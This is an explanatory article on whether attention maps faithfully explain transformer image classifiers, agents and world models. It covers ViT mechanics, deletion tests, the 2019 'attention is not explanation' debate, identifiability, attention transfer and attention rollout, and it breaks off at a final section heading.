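# Attention maps as explanations in transformer vision and world models

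## What an attention map shows and what an explanation must do

An attention map displays numbers that a transformer computes while it processes its input. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, a neural-network design, for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Image classifiers, models that answer questions about pictures, game-playing programs and learned simulators now use it too. A transformer repeatedly builds new descriptions of its input by averaging older ones, and the attention weights are the shares in each average. An image coloured by those weights looks much like a record of where somebody looked. Vaswani and colleagues already suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models". Whether a map of weights explains an output depends on how the weights arise and what the model does with them afterwards.

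### From image to tokens

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, each a vector, or list of numbers. In text, a token is roughly a word. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a token. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned matrix turns these values into the patch's token, and the model adds a learned position vector to mark the patch's place on the grid.

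The sequence also includes a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. It starts out the same for every image and collects information from the other tokens layer by layer. Its final state goes to the classifier that outputs "goldfish" or "sheep", which is why most heatmaps of image classifiers show the class token's attention weights. A model doesn't need a class token, though. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the patch tokens at the end works about as well with a suitable learning rate, and a model built that way has no class-token weights to map.

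### One attention head, with numbers

The model multiplies every token by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To update the class token, it compares the class token's query with the key of every token, turns the comparisons into weights, and averages the value vectors with those weights. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

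$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Each query and key vector has d entries. Dot products tend to be larger when d is larger, and dividing by √d offsets this. The softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total for its row, so each token's weights are positive and sum to 1.

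An imaginary picture has three patches, showing sky, bird and branch. The class token's query is (2, 0, 1, 0), so d is 4 and √d is 2. We leave out the class token's weight on itself to keep the sum short.

| Patch | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.07, 0.13) |
| Bird | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (4, 0) | (0.98, 0) |
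| Branch | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.27) |

The head's output is the sum of the last column, (1.05, 0.40). A heatmap of this head would be brightest on the sky, which has two thirds of the weight. But most of the output comes from the bird, and even the branch, with 9% of the weight, contributes a longer vector than the sky.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) compared each attention weight in BERT, a language model, with the length of the weighted vector that enters the sum. BERT places large weights on separator tokens, which only mark where a passage ends, but the vectors those weights multiply are so short that the separators contribute little. The rank correlation between a weight and the length of the vector it multiplies was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words, so this cancelling occurs mostly with special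 tokens and punctuation. One possible explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to collect, and putting weight on a very short vector barely changes the output. This evidence comes from text, but the arithmetic is the same for image patches.

### What surrounds the weights

A single computation of this kind is an attention head. ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, runs 12 heads side by side in each layer, every head with its own matrices. Another learned matrix then mixes the heads' outputs into one vector per token. A residual connection adds that vector to what the token already held, so attention amends a token and does not replace it. Finally a feed-forward network, two further learned layers, transforms each token separately, and the model adds that result as well. For layer ℓ,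 with z for the tokens, MSA for the multi-head attention, MLP for the feed-forward network and LN for a step that normalises each vector:

$$z'_{\ell}=\text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))+z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_{\ell}=\text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_{\ell}))+z'_{\ell}$$

An attention weight on a patch affects the class score only through the value vector, the mixing matrix, the sum with the token's earlier contents, the feed-forward network, all later layers and the classifier. Any of these can shrink or cancel the weight's effect.

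A second complication, which a heatmap does not show, is that tokens exchange information from the start. Some heads in the lowest layers of the vision transformer already spread their weights over most of the image, so by the last layer the token at the bird's position may carry a good deal of information about the branch. A bright square in a late-layer map marks a position in the sequence, and saying that the token there contains the pixels under the square requires a further assumption.

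### How a heatmap gets drawn

*A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) makes a basic attention map from the weight matrix of one head in one layer. It takes the class token's row, drops the class token's weight on itself, and arranges the remaining 196 numbers in a 14 by 14 grid. To produce a full-size picture, *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) adds the usual steps of interpolating the grid to 224 by 224 pixels and then rescaling the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.

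Interpolation and rescaling both make the map look more informative than it is. Interpolation produces smooth blobs that appear to show detail finer than the 16-pixel patches. Rescaling removes the absolute size of the weights. If attention were spread evenly over 197 tokens, each weight would be about 0.005. After rescaling, a map that peaks at 0.01, about twice that, looks as red as one that peaks at 0.6.

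An attention map also depends on which weights one draws. ViT-Base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention matrices for every image. Dallain and colleagues normally use the last layer and take the maximum over the heads. Others take the average, and the two rules can disagree. A patch with a weight of 0.60 in one head and zero in the other eleven averages 0.05, while a patch with 0.10 in all twelve averages 0.10. The maximum therefore ranks the first patch higher, while the average ranks the second higher. Dosovitskiy and colleagues averaged the heads and then multiplied the matrices of all layers together, a method called attention rollout. *There is More to Attention* (2025) objects that such averaging can blur important patterns and is not specific to any class. The class token's row of weights is the same whichever label one asks about, so on its own it cannot show why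 a model answered "cow" rather than "sheep".

An attention map's usefulness depends on the layer it comes from. Dallain and colleagues used maps from DINO, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, to choose small regions of a picture. They revealed these regions to the classifier one after another and recorded its accuracy. Regions chosen using first-layer maps gave lower accuracy than randomly chosen ones. The maps became useful only deeper in the network, with a sharp gain after the third layer. A heatmap is therefore hard to interpret if its caption omits the layer and the rule for combining heads.

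### Agents and world models

Attention weights also occur in models that choose actions. In reinforcement learning, an agent, the program that makes the decisions, learns by trial and error. It receives the state of its environment, picks an action, and then receives a numerical reward and a new state. *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard terms. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In a video game, the screen stands in for the state and the joystick moves are the actions. A heatmap over a game frame is meant to explain a move, but it is harder to check by eye than a heatmap over a photograph, because a frame has no correct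 label and a move may bring a reward only many steps later.

A world model predicts what the environment will do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines one common kind as a probability distribution $p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$ over the next observation, given the history and the current action. Without the action, it is a video-prediction model, which averages over whatever behaviour its training data contain, and this limits its use for planning. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, divided an agent into a large world model and a small controller, and showed that the controller could train entirely inside the world model's simulation of a game and then play the real one. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes later systems that also simulate candidate action sequences in a compressed internal space and pick a promising one. In a transformer world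 model, tokens can represent past actions as well as parts of past frames, so an attention map may cover time as well as the image. The output to explain is a prediction of the next observation.

### Placement, dependence and strategy

People use heatmaps to support claims of quite different strength. Suppose an agent plays a tennis-like video game and its heatmap is bright on the ball.

The weakest claim is about where a head puts its attention weight, for example that one head in one layer put 40% of its weight on the tokens that cover the ball. This claim is true if the software reads out the right matrix.

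A stronger claim is that the agent's move depends on the ball, so the agent would act differently if the ball were moved or erased. Testing this requires changing the input and running the model again, because the attention map alone can't settle it.

A still stronger claim is that the agent follows a particular strategy, such as tracking the ball and steering its paddle into the ball's path. Showing that the agent depends on the ball is not enough to establish this, because an agent that had memorised a fixed series of moves, and used the ball's appearance only as the signal to begin, would also fail if the ball vanished. Testing a claim about strategy requires many situations, including some in which rival strategies lead to different moves. Preferably, it also includes an account of which internal parts of the agent produce the behaviour.

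Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, make much the same distinctions. In their account, attention visualisation mainly shows what the model attended to, ablation shows what would happen without a given part, and mechanistic research studies how the model solves a whole class of problems. They also note that early work assumed, usually without saying so, that heavily weighted tokens matter for the decision. Later experiments on language models cast doubt on this assumption, partly by showing that very different attention weights can accompany the same prediction.

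A map can be useful without showing what the model depends on. Dallain and colleagues cut out the small square that DINO's map ranked highest in each image and gave it to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. ResNet-50 classified these squares more accurately than squares from the image's centre or squares picked by models of human gaze. DINO's attention evidently finds informative parts of a picture. But the experiment tested how well another network could use those parts, so it doesn't show how much DINO's own classifier relies on them when it has the whole image.

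### Faithfulness, plausibility and the deletion test

The standard terms for this gap come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these heatmaps because highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, but none of the heatmaps would reflect how the system reached its answer. So neither users' approval nor their improved performance is evidence that an explanation is faithful.

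With images, people can make the opposite error and underrate a faithful map. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out in *RISE* that a classifier may recognise cows by the grass they stand on. A faithful map of that classifier would highlight the grass, and a human judge would mark it down for missing the cow.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find some input on which it fails. They think it more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or range of inputs. They also argue that a claim that an architecture is interpretable by design needs testing like any other. This will matter for attention bottlenecks, where the part of the model that decides gets visual information only through attention. Researchers still have no direct measure of faithfulness. According to the thesis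 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rely on proxies with differing assumptions, and the results vary across tasks and models. For vision transformers, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends treating attention maps as qualitative visualisations, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, describes raw attention as only a partial view of the information flow.

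The most common proxy for images is the deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed along with the insertion test. Deletion removes pixels in the heatmap's order of importance, starting with the most important, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones the output depends on, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map makes the probability rise early and the area large. Both tests can score any saliency map, whether or not it comes from attention weights, without a human judge.

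Both tests treat the ranking of pixels as if each region contributed on its own. If either of a bird's wings is enough for the label, removing one changes little, and the test will wrongly count that wing as unimportant. The altered images can also mislead the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that it may label an oval patch of pixels on a plain background a "balloon", so they start insertion from a blurred image.

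## Different attention weights, same prediction

Researchers can also test a heatmap by changing the attention weights inside the model instead of deleting parts of the picture. If the heatmap explains why a classifier answered "goldfish", very different weights should produce a different answer, or at least a less confident one. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2019 and use text classifiers, whose attention layers rely on the same arithmetic.

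### The 2019 experiments on text

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text forwards and backwards and keeps a vector, or state, for each word. An attention layer takes a weighted average of the states, and a classifier turns the average into a prediction. Jain and Wallace would accept the weights as an explanation only if they agreed with other measures of a word's importance and if different weights led to different predictions. They argued that if different weights give the same prediction, those weights explain it just as well as the original ones.

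"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared the result with two other rankings. One used gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in a word. The other used how much the prediction changed when each word was removed in turn. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On six of seven two-way classification tasks, the correlation with gradients averaged between 0.35 and 0.47. On the seventh, distinguishing baseball posts from hockey posts, it was only about 0.1.

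When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that handles every word separately, the averages rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. They suspect that the BiLSTM's states cause the mismatch, since each state may hold information from the whole text. If so, a heavy weight on the state at "waste" is partly a weight on other words. Tokens in the later layers of a vision transformer have the same problem.

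For the second property, they kept a text's states fixed, shuffled its attention weights among the words 100 times, and recomputed the prediction each time. For many texts the median change was small, even when a single word had held a large share of the weight. Next, with the model's parameters fixed, they used an optimiser to search for the weights that differed most from the originals for each text while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to about 0.69, and the search often found weights close to the maximum. In one hostile film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", but the model gave the review the same firmly negative score of 0.01 with either set.

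The diabetes task, in which the model reads a hospital discharge summary and decides whether the patient has diabetes, was an exception. Shuffling the attention weights changed the model's positive answers a great deal, and for those answers the search found only alternative weights that were fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words reveal the diagnosis, so the model's answer changes when those words lose their weight. For negative answers, the search easily found very different weights.

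Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the conclusions drawn from the altered weights. They objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and then picked new weights for each text separately. The average film review in the dataset has 179 words and the output is a single number, so, unsurprisingly, some other weighting gives the same number. They argued that a serious rival explanation should come from a complete model that produces its own alternative weights for all the texts.

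They first ran a simpler check, training the BiLSTM with its attention frozen so that every word gets the same weight. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and run from 0 to 1. Its last three columns come from a separate test with a simpler network.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned attention | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, BiLSTM's weights | Simple network, adversarial weights |
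|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

Equal weights barely reduced performance on the last two tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both, since attention can't explain much in a model that performs about as well without it. Performance fell most on the diabetes task, where Jain and Wallace had found that altered weights change the answer.

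Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole adversarial models to imitate the original model's predictions while attending to different words. For each text the loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\parallel\alpha_b)$$

where a marks the adversary and b the original. TVD is the distance between their predictions, KL is the divergence between their attention weights, and λ sets how much the difference in attention counts. Such adversaries do exist. On each of the four remaining datasets, one came within 0.01 of the original F1 score while its weights differed from the original ones by more than 0.4, on average, on the scale that ends at 0.69. But the search for separate weights for each text had greatly exaggerated the freedom. For the same distance in attention, a complete model had to accept larger changes in its predictions.

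Some of that distance is also ordinary variation between training runs. When Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the original model with different random seeds, the weights were quite different for negative diabetes answers but hardly changed for the SST reviews.

The simple network in the table processes each word separately and averages the word vectors using weights supplied from outside. The BiLSTM's weights improved its performance on all four datasets. Adversarial weights were worse than equal ones on both sets of film reviews, though on anemia they did as well as the BiLSTM's. The learned weights evidently carry information about which words matter for the task. But like the ResNet-50 experiment with DINO's squares, this test does not show how much the BiLSTM itself depends on them.

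Wiegreffe and Pinter's position was fairly close to Jain and Wallace's. They agreed that adversarial weights exist for some tasks and that this should concern anyone who wants to use attention as the one faithful explanation of a prediction. They defended attention as a plausible explanation, but not necessarily the only one. Jain and Wallace's warning about faithfulness therefore still holds, but how much the weights can change without changing the prediction depends on the task, and they can change less when a single model has to produce all the alternative weights.

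### Why the weights need not be unique

Different attention weights can lead to the same prediction partly because different weighted averages of the value vectors can be equal. Suppose three image patches have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). A head outputs (0.5, 0.5) with either the weights (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) or the weights (0.05, 0.05, 0.90). The first heatmap is bright on the first two patches and the second is bright on the third, but the rest of the network receives the same vector from the head in both cases.

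With these value vectors, adding any multiple of (1, 1, −2) to the weights leaves the output unchanged, because (1, 0) + (0, 1) − 2 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0, 0). The new weights still sum to 1 because the entries of (1, 1, −2) sum to 0.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out the general case. Write a for one row of attention weights and T for the matrix that holds each token's value vector after the mixing step. The head's contribution is then aT. A change ã in the weights has no effect on it, and leaves a valid row of weights, when

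$$\tilde{a}T=0, \qquad \sum_i \tilde{a}_i=0, \qquad a_i+\tilde{a}_i\ge 0 \text{ for every } i$$

If value vectors have $d_v$ entries, the condition ãT = 0 gives at most $d_v$ independent equations, and the condition on the sum adds one more. With n tokens there are n unknowns, so the weights can change in at least n − $d_v$ − 1 independent directions.

ViT-B/16, the Base model with 16-pixel patches, has 197 tokens, counting the class token. The model divides each token's 768 entries among 12 heads, so a value vector has 64 entries. Each row of weights in each head can therefore change in at least 197 − 64 − 1 = 132 independent directions without changing the head's output. This number depends heavily on how many patches the image is cut into, and the output constrains a more detailed heatmap less. With 32-pixel patches, the same picture gives only 50 tokens, and the formula doesn't guarantee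 any such directions. A picture of 384 by 384 pixels with 16-pixel patches gives 577 tokens and at least 512 directions.

Attention weights can't be negative, which limits how far they can move. Since the softmax makes every weight positive, a small step is possible in each of these directions, but it must stop when a weight reaches zero. Starting from (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), for example, we can take at most 0.10 away from the third token. Brunner and colleagues point out that the possible step may be very small when a direction lowers a weight that is already close to zero, and that possibly no step can be taken when one token holds all the weight. A sharply peaked map over 197 tokens has many weights close to zero. So other weights along the 132 directions would give the same output, but the resulting map might not look very different.

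Another objection is that a head may be unable to produce the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) includes this limit in its definition, counting alternative weights only if the head can compute them from queries and keys.

If the keys stay fixed, a small change to the query will normally change the output. A query in ViT-B/16 has 64 entries, so different queries can produce at most a 64-dimensional family of weight rows within the 196-dimensional space of all rows that sum to 1. The rows that give one particular output typically form a 132-dimensional family. Because 64 and 132 add up to exactly 196, the two families will usually meet only at isolated points, as two lines in a plane do.

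Changing the learned matrices would allow much more variation in the attention weights. For a single image, suitable query and key matrices could produce almost any row of weights, because each token has 768 entries and there are only 197 tokens to score. But the same matrices have to work for every other image too. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models met this requirement for text, though how much their predictions changed as a result varied by dataset.

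Instead of asking which alternatives are realistic, one can try to discard the part of the weights that makes no difference. Brunner and colleagues split each row of weights into a part that T turns into zero and a part perpendicular to it. They call the perpendicular part effective attention:

$$a^{\perp}=a-\text{Projection}_{\text{LN}(T)}(a)$$

Here LN(T) is the set of all vectors that give zero when multiplied by T. In the three-token example, it consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −2). Both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) reduce to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the two heatmaps become the same map, which looks like neither original.

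Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT, effective attention equals raw attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and that the two become less correlated as texts get longer. The raw weights in BERT's middle layers peak on separator tokens, but this peak disappears in effective attention. This fits the finding of Kobayashi and colleagues that the separators' value vectors are very short, because a weight on a zero vector would drop out of effective attention completely.

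Effective attention can be negative, which makes it awkward to draw as a heatmap. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) proposed a variant called efficient attention, which projects the weights in a way that also preserves their sum. They claim to prove that the resulting weights can't be negative, but the three-token example is a counterexample. Their projection turns weights of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) into about (0.76, −0.09, 0.33), which sum to 1 and leave the output unchanged but include a negative entry. Naim and Asher tested their method on the 2019 text models, and the predictions stayed practically the same, as expected from the algebra.

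Both corrections also stop at the output of a single head, and later layers may still cancel what that head contributes.

### Vision transformers and small changes to the image

To repeat the 2019 experiments directly, an experimenter would shuffle a trained vision transformer's attention weights, or make them all equal, while it processes an image, and record whether the predicted label changes. The result would be harder to interpret than it was for text. Jain and Wallace's model had one attention layer, just before the classifier. ViT-B/16 has 12, and a change in the third alters the tokens from which all later layers compute their weights. The experimenter would have to decide whether to let those later weights change or hold them fixed.

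Researchers have tried a narrower intervention on an agent that plays Atari games, suppressing only the small attention weights. For image classifiers, some evidence comes from making small changes to the image and from training new networks with attention maps taken from other networks. Neither kind of experiment replicates the 2019 tests.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* that a vision transformer's attention map can shift when the image changes so little that a person would hardly notice. They used a standard attack that adjusts the image's colour values step by step, changing each value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. After the attack, a map that had covered the object could move to the wrong part of the picture.

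To measure stability, they compared the k highest-ranked patches before and after the change:

$$V_k(x,x')=\frac{1}{k}\,|T_k(x)\cap T_k(x')|$$

Here x and x′ are the two attention vectors, and $T_k$ picks out the k patches with the largest entries. If seven of the top ten patches stay in the top ten, the overlap is 0.7. Hu and colleagues call an attention module faithful if, for every image within a chosen distance of the original, the overlap stays above a set threshold and the predicted class probabilities stay close to those for the original. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model (a generative network trained to take noise out of images), and give the cleaned image to the vision transformer. The added noise is meant to mask the attacker's careful adjustments, and the diffusion model is then meant to remove both.

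They tested the remedy by scoring the overlap between heatmaps of attacked images and outlines of the objects, with 1 for a perfect match. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated this experiment on ImageNet photographs. The main results use Transformer Attribution, which combines gradients with relevance scores, so they provide little evidence about raw attention weights. Kurek and colleagues therefore also tried the remedy on raw attention, and on DeiT, a vision transformer trained differently.

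| Maps of attacked images | Without remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution, ViT (Hu and colleagues) | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Transformer Attribution, ViT (Kurek and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Raw attention, ViT (Kurek and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Raw attention, DeiT (Kurek and colleagues) | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The replication confirms that the remedy helps Transformer Attribution. For raw attention, the remedy produces a small gain in one model and a loss in the other. Kurek and colleagues also give a reason to prefer their lower baseline. The original Transformer Attribution paper reported an overlap of 0.62 for unattacked images, so Hu and colleagues' figures show no damage from the attack on this measure. On another measure, the attacked maps scored higher than the intact ones, 0.90 against 0.86. In the replication, the attack lowered the overlap from 0.62 to 0.52,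 which is a more believable effect.

Kurek and colleagues had to work from an outdated demonstration because the original authors never supplied the code behind the published results. This may explain some of the differences. They also found a counterexample to a theorem meant to guarantee that the label would not change, though a small correction fixes the theorem. They judged the proof of a second theorem insufficient. The remedy sometimes made producing a heatmap more than ten times slower.

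Kurek and colleagues' most important objection is to the word "faithful". Hu and colleagues' definition is about stability, and Kurek and colleagues would rather call the result a robust vision transformer. A head that ranked the patches in the same order for every image would have a perfect overlap score but wouldn't help explain any particular prediction. Stability can even be a fault, because if an attack changes the model's prediction from "cow" to "sheep", a faithful map may have to change too. Hu and colleagues' attack can change the label along with the map, so their results show that maps are fragile but don't give a clean case of two maps with one prediction. The same is true of the attack in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (Zheng, Li and Liu, 2026), which corrupts a vision transformer's attention maps and also changes its prediction.

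### Copying attention into a new network

Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, found that copying attention weights into another network can help that network a great deal, which we wouldn't expect if the weights were more or less arbitrary. They started from a large vision transformer, the teacher, which had learned to reconstruct missing parts of images. The usual approach is to fine-tune such a network, which means continuing to train all its weights on the new task. Li and colleagues instead trained a second network, the student, which used the teacher's attention maps for each image in place of its own. The student learned everything else from scratch, including its value vectors and feed-forward layers.

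In a second version, called attention distillation, the student computes its own maps, and the training loss penalises differences from the teacher's. After training, the student runs without the teacher. The accuracies are for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

| How the network was trained | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| From scratch, with no teacher | 83.0 |
| With maps copied from the pretrained teacher | 85.1 |
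| With attention distillation from the pretrained teacher | 85.7 |
| By fine-tuning the whole pretrained network | 85.7 |
| With maps copied from an untrained teacher | 72.7 |

Copied maps recovered 2.1 of the 2.7 percentage points that pretraining adds here, and distillation recovered all 2.7. Maps from an untrained teacher lowered the student's accuracy by more than ten points. Attention matters more in this setting than in the news classifiers, where equal weights did almost as well as learned ones. Still, the student with the untrained teacher's maps labelled nearly three quarters of the images correctly, so its other parts could learn to work with untrained attention patterns.

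This is strong evidence that attention patterns affect what a network can learn, but much weaker evidence that a heatmap explains a particular label. The student's long training adjusts its other weights to suit the teacher's maps, whereas Jain and Wallace changed the attention of a model that was already trained. Retraining a network therefore doesn't show whether a trained classifier would have kept its prediction under different attention weights.

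The copying experiment also shows the reverse case, where the same maps accompany different outputs. The teacher and student have identical attention maps in all 24 layers, but the teacher was trained to reconstruct pictures and the student names the objects in them. The difference must come from the value vectors and feed-forward layers, which an attention map does not show.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the student had relearned the teacher's internal features and found that it had not. The student's features differed from those of the fine-tuned network about as much as the features of a network trained from scratch did. Averaging the predictions of a distilled student and the fine-tuned network raised accuracy to 86.3%, so the two networks must make partly different mistakes.

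The student also did not need the teacher's exact maps. When Li and colleagues copied only the queries and let the student learn its own keys, its attention could differ from the teacher's, and accuracy was 85.6%, slightly higher than with the full maps. Copying maps from only the last 15 of the 24 layers, or from 12 of the 16 heads in each layer, gave nearly the full benefit.

The benefit shrinks when the new images differ from those the teacher learned from. On the 2017 edition of iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, a student with copied maps reached 69.1% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for fine-tuning and 49.7% for training from scratch. The benefit also depends on the teacher. With maps from MoCo-v3, which learned by a different method, the student reached 82.5% on ImageNet, slightly worse than a network with no teacher.

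Qin, Yang and colleagues followed this up in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026), testing 20 teachers from 11 families of vision transformer. Seven families helped the student under both methods. With teachers from the other four (DINOv2, a version of DINOv2 with extra tokens called registers, CLIP and BEiTv2), students did worse than those trained from scratch, by up to 5.1 points. Qin, Yang and colleagues copied and froze the learned matrices of the attention layers, whereas Li and colleagues copied the finished maps. But distillation works the same way in both studies, and it failed for the same four families. With the small DINOv2 model as teacher, a distilled student reached 61.7% after a short training run, compared with 63.1% for a student without a teacher. Training for five times as long did not close the gap.

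Qin and colleagues traced the failures to differences in architecture. The four families contain components that the standard student lacks, such as LayerScale, which rescales a layer's output by learned factors. When the researchers added the missing components to the student, with random starting values, teachers from all four families began to help it. The components did not improve a student trained without a teacher, so they must have made the teacher's attention usable. The same attention patterns can therefore help one network and harm a slightly different one.

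They also initialized students with parts of a teacher's weights and then trained the whole network. For the three teachers they tried, copying only the feed-forward layers helped more than copying only the attention layers. With DeiT, the feed-forward layers added 11.7 points and the attention layers added 5.7. With DINOv2, the feed-forward layers added 3.9 points, while the attention layers lowered performance by 1.6. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining mainly teaches a network where to send information.

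Qin and colleagues measured how accurately each teacher's attention maps located the objects in a picture. Ranking the teachers by this accuracy did not predict which families would transfer successfully. When the researchers repaired a failing student by adding the missing components, its maps did not consistently locate objects more accurately.

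## Attention rollout in image classifiers

By the last layer of a vision transformer, each token has mixed in so much information from other tokens that a heatmap of that layer's attention may highlight the wrong patches. Attention rollout is meant to correct for this by combining the attention matrices of all layers. Abnar and Zuidema proposed it for text in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), and Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied it to images the same year. It is now a common baseline, and most newer methods outperform it, though usually in comparisons run by the researchers who proposed those methods.

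### Multiplying the layers together

Rollout first averages the attention heads in each layer, which Abnar and Zuidema do "for simplicity". This gives one matrix W per layer. Each row of W holds the weights for updating one token and sums to 1.

The next step accounts for the residual connection, which adds a token's old contents to whatever attention brings in. If V holds the tokens of one layer, and attention does nothing except average them with the weights W, the tokens of the next layer are

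$$V_{\ell+1}=V_{\ell}+WV_{\ell}=(I+W)V_{\ell}$$

The identity matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it represents every token keeping what it had. The rows of I + W sum to 2. Halving them gives

$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

Finally, rollout multiplies these matrices across all L layers:

$$\text{rollout}=A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Attention rollout treats each entry of A as the share of a token's information that comes from another token one layer below. Multiplying the shares along a route from the class token back to an input patch gives that route's share, and the matrix product adds up the shares of all the routes. The class token's row of the product becomes the heatmap.

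This example uses a network with two layers and a picture with two patches. Each triple lists the shares of the class token, patch 1 and patch 2.

| Token updated in layer 1 | Averaged weights | After mixing with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
| Patch 1 | (0, 0.1, 0.9) | (0, 0.55, 0.45) |
| Patch 2 | (0, 0.1, 0.9) | (0, 0.05, 0.95) |

In layer 2 the class token has the weights (0.2, 0.8, 0), which become (0.6, 0.4, 0) after mixing. A heatmap of this last layer would be bright on patch 1 and completely dark on patch 2. Rollout instead gives

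$$0.6\,(0.6,\,0.2,\,0.2)+0.4\,(0,\,0.55,\,0.45)=(0.36,\,0.34,\,0.30)$$

The two patches get almost equal rollout scores. Patch 2 gets 0.12 through the class token, which attended to it in layer 1, and 0.18 through patch 1's token, which already contained much of patch 2's information when the class token attended to patch 1's token.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the same shares as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from the class token to each input. In this example, all three tokens get 0.6. Attention flow tends to spread importance evenly over a group of tokens and is too slow for large tests on images.

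Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer that reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and measured the effect on the predicted probability. The rank correlation between these effects and the class token's attention averaged 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. Raw weights from the first layer did almost as well, at 0.69, presumably because the tokens had not mixed yet. Rollout hardly helped with a pretrained language model that classifies film reviews, where its correlation with gradients was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because rollout makes many simplifying assumptions, and they note that it favours the start of the sequence in models whose tokens can attend only to earlier ones.

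### Heads, residual shares and value vectors

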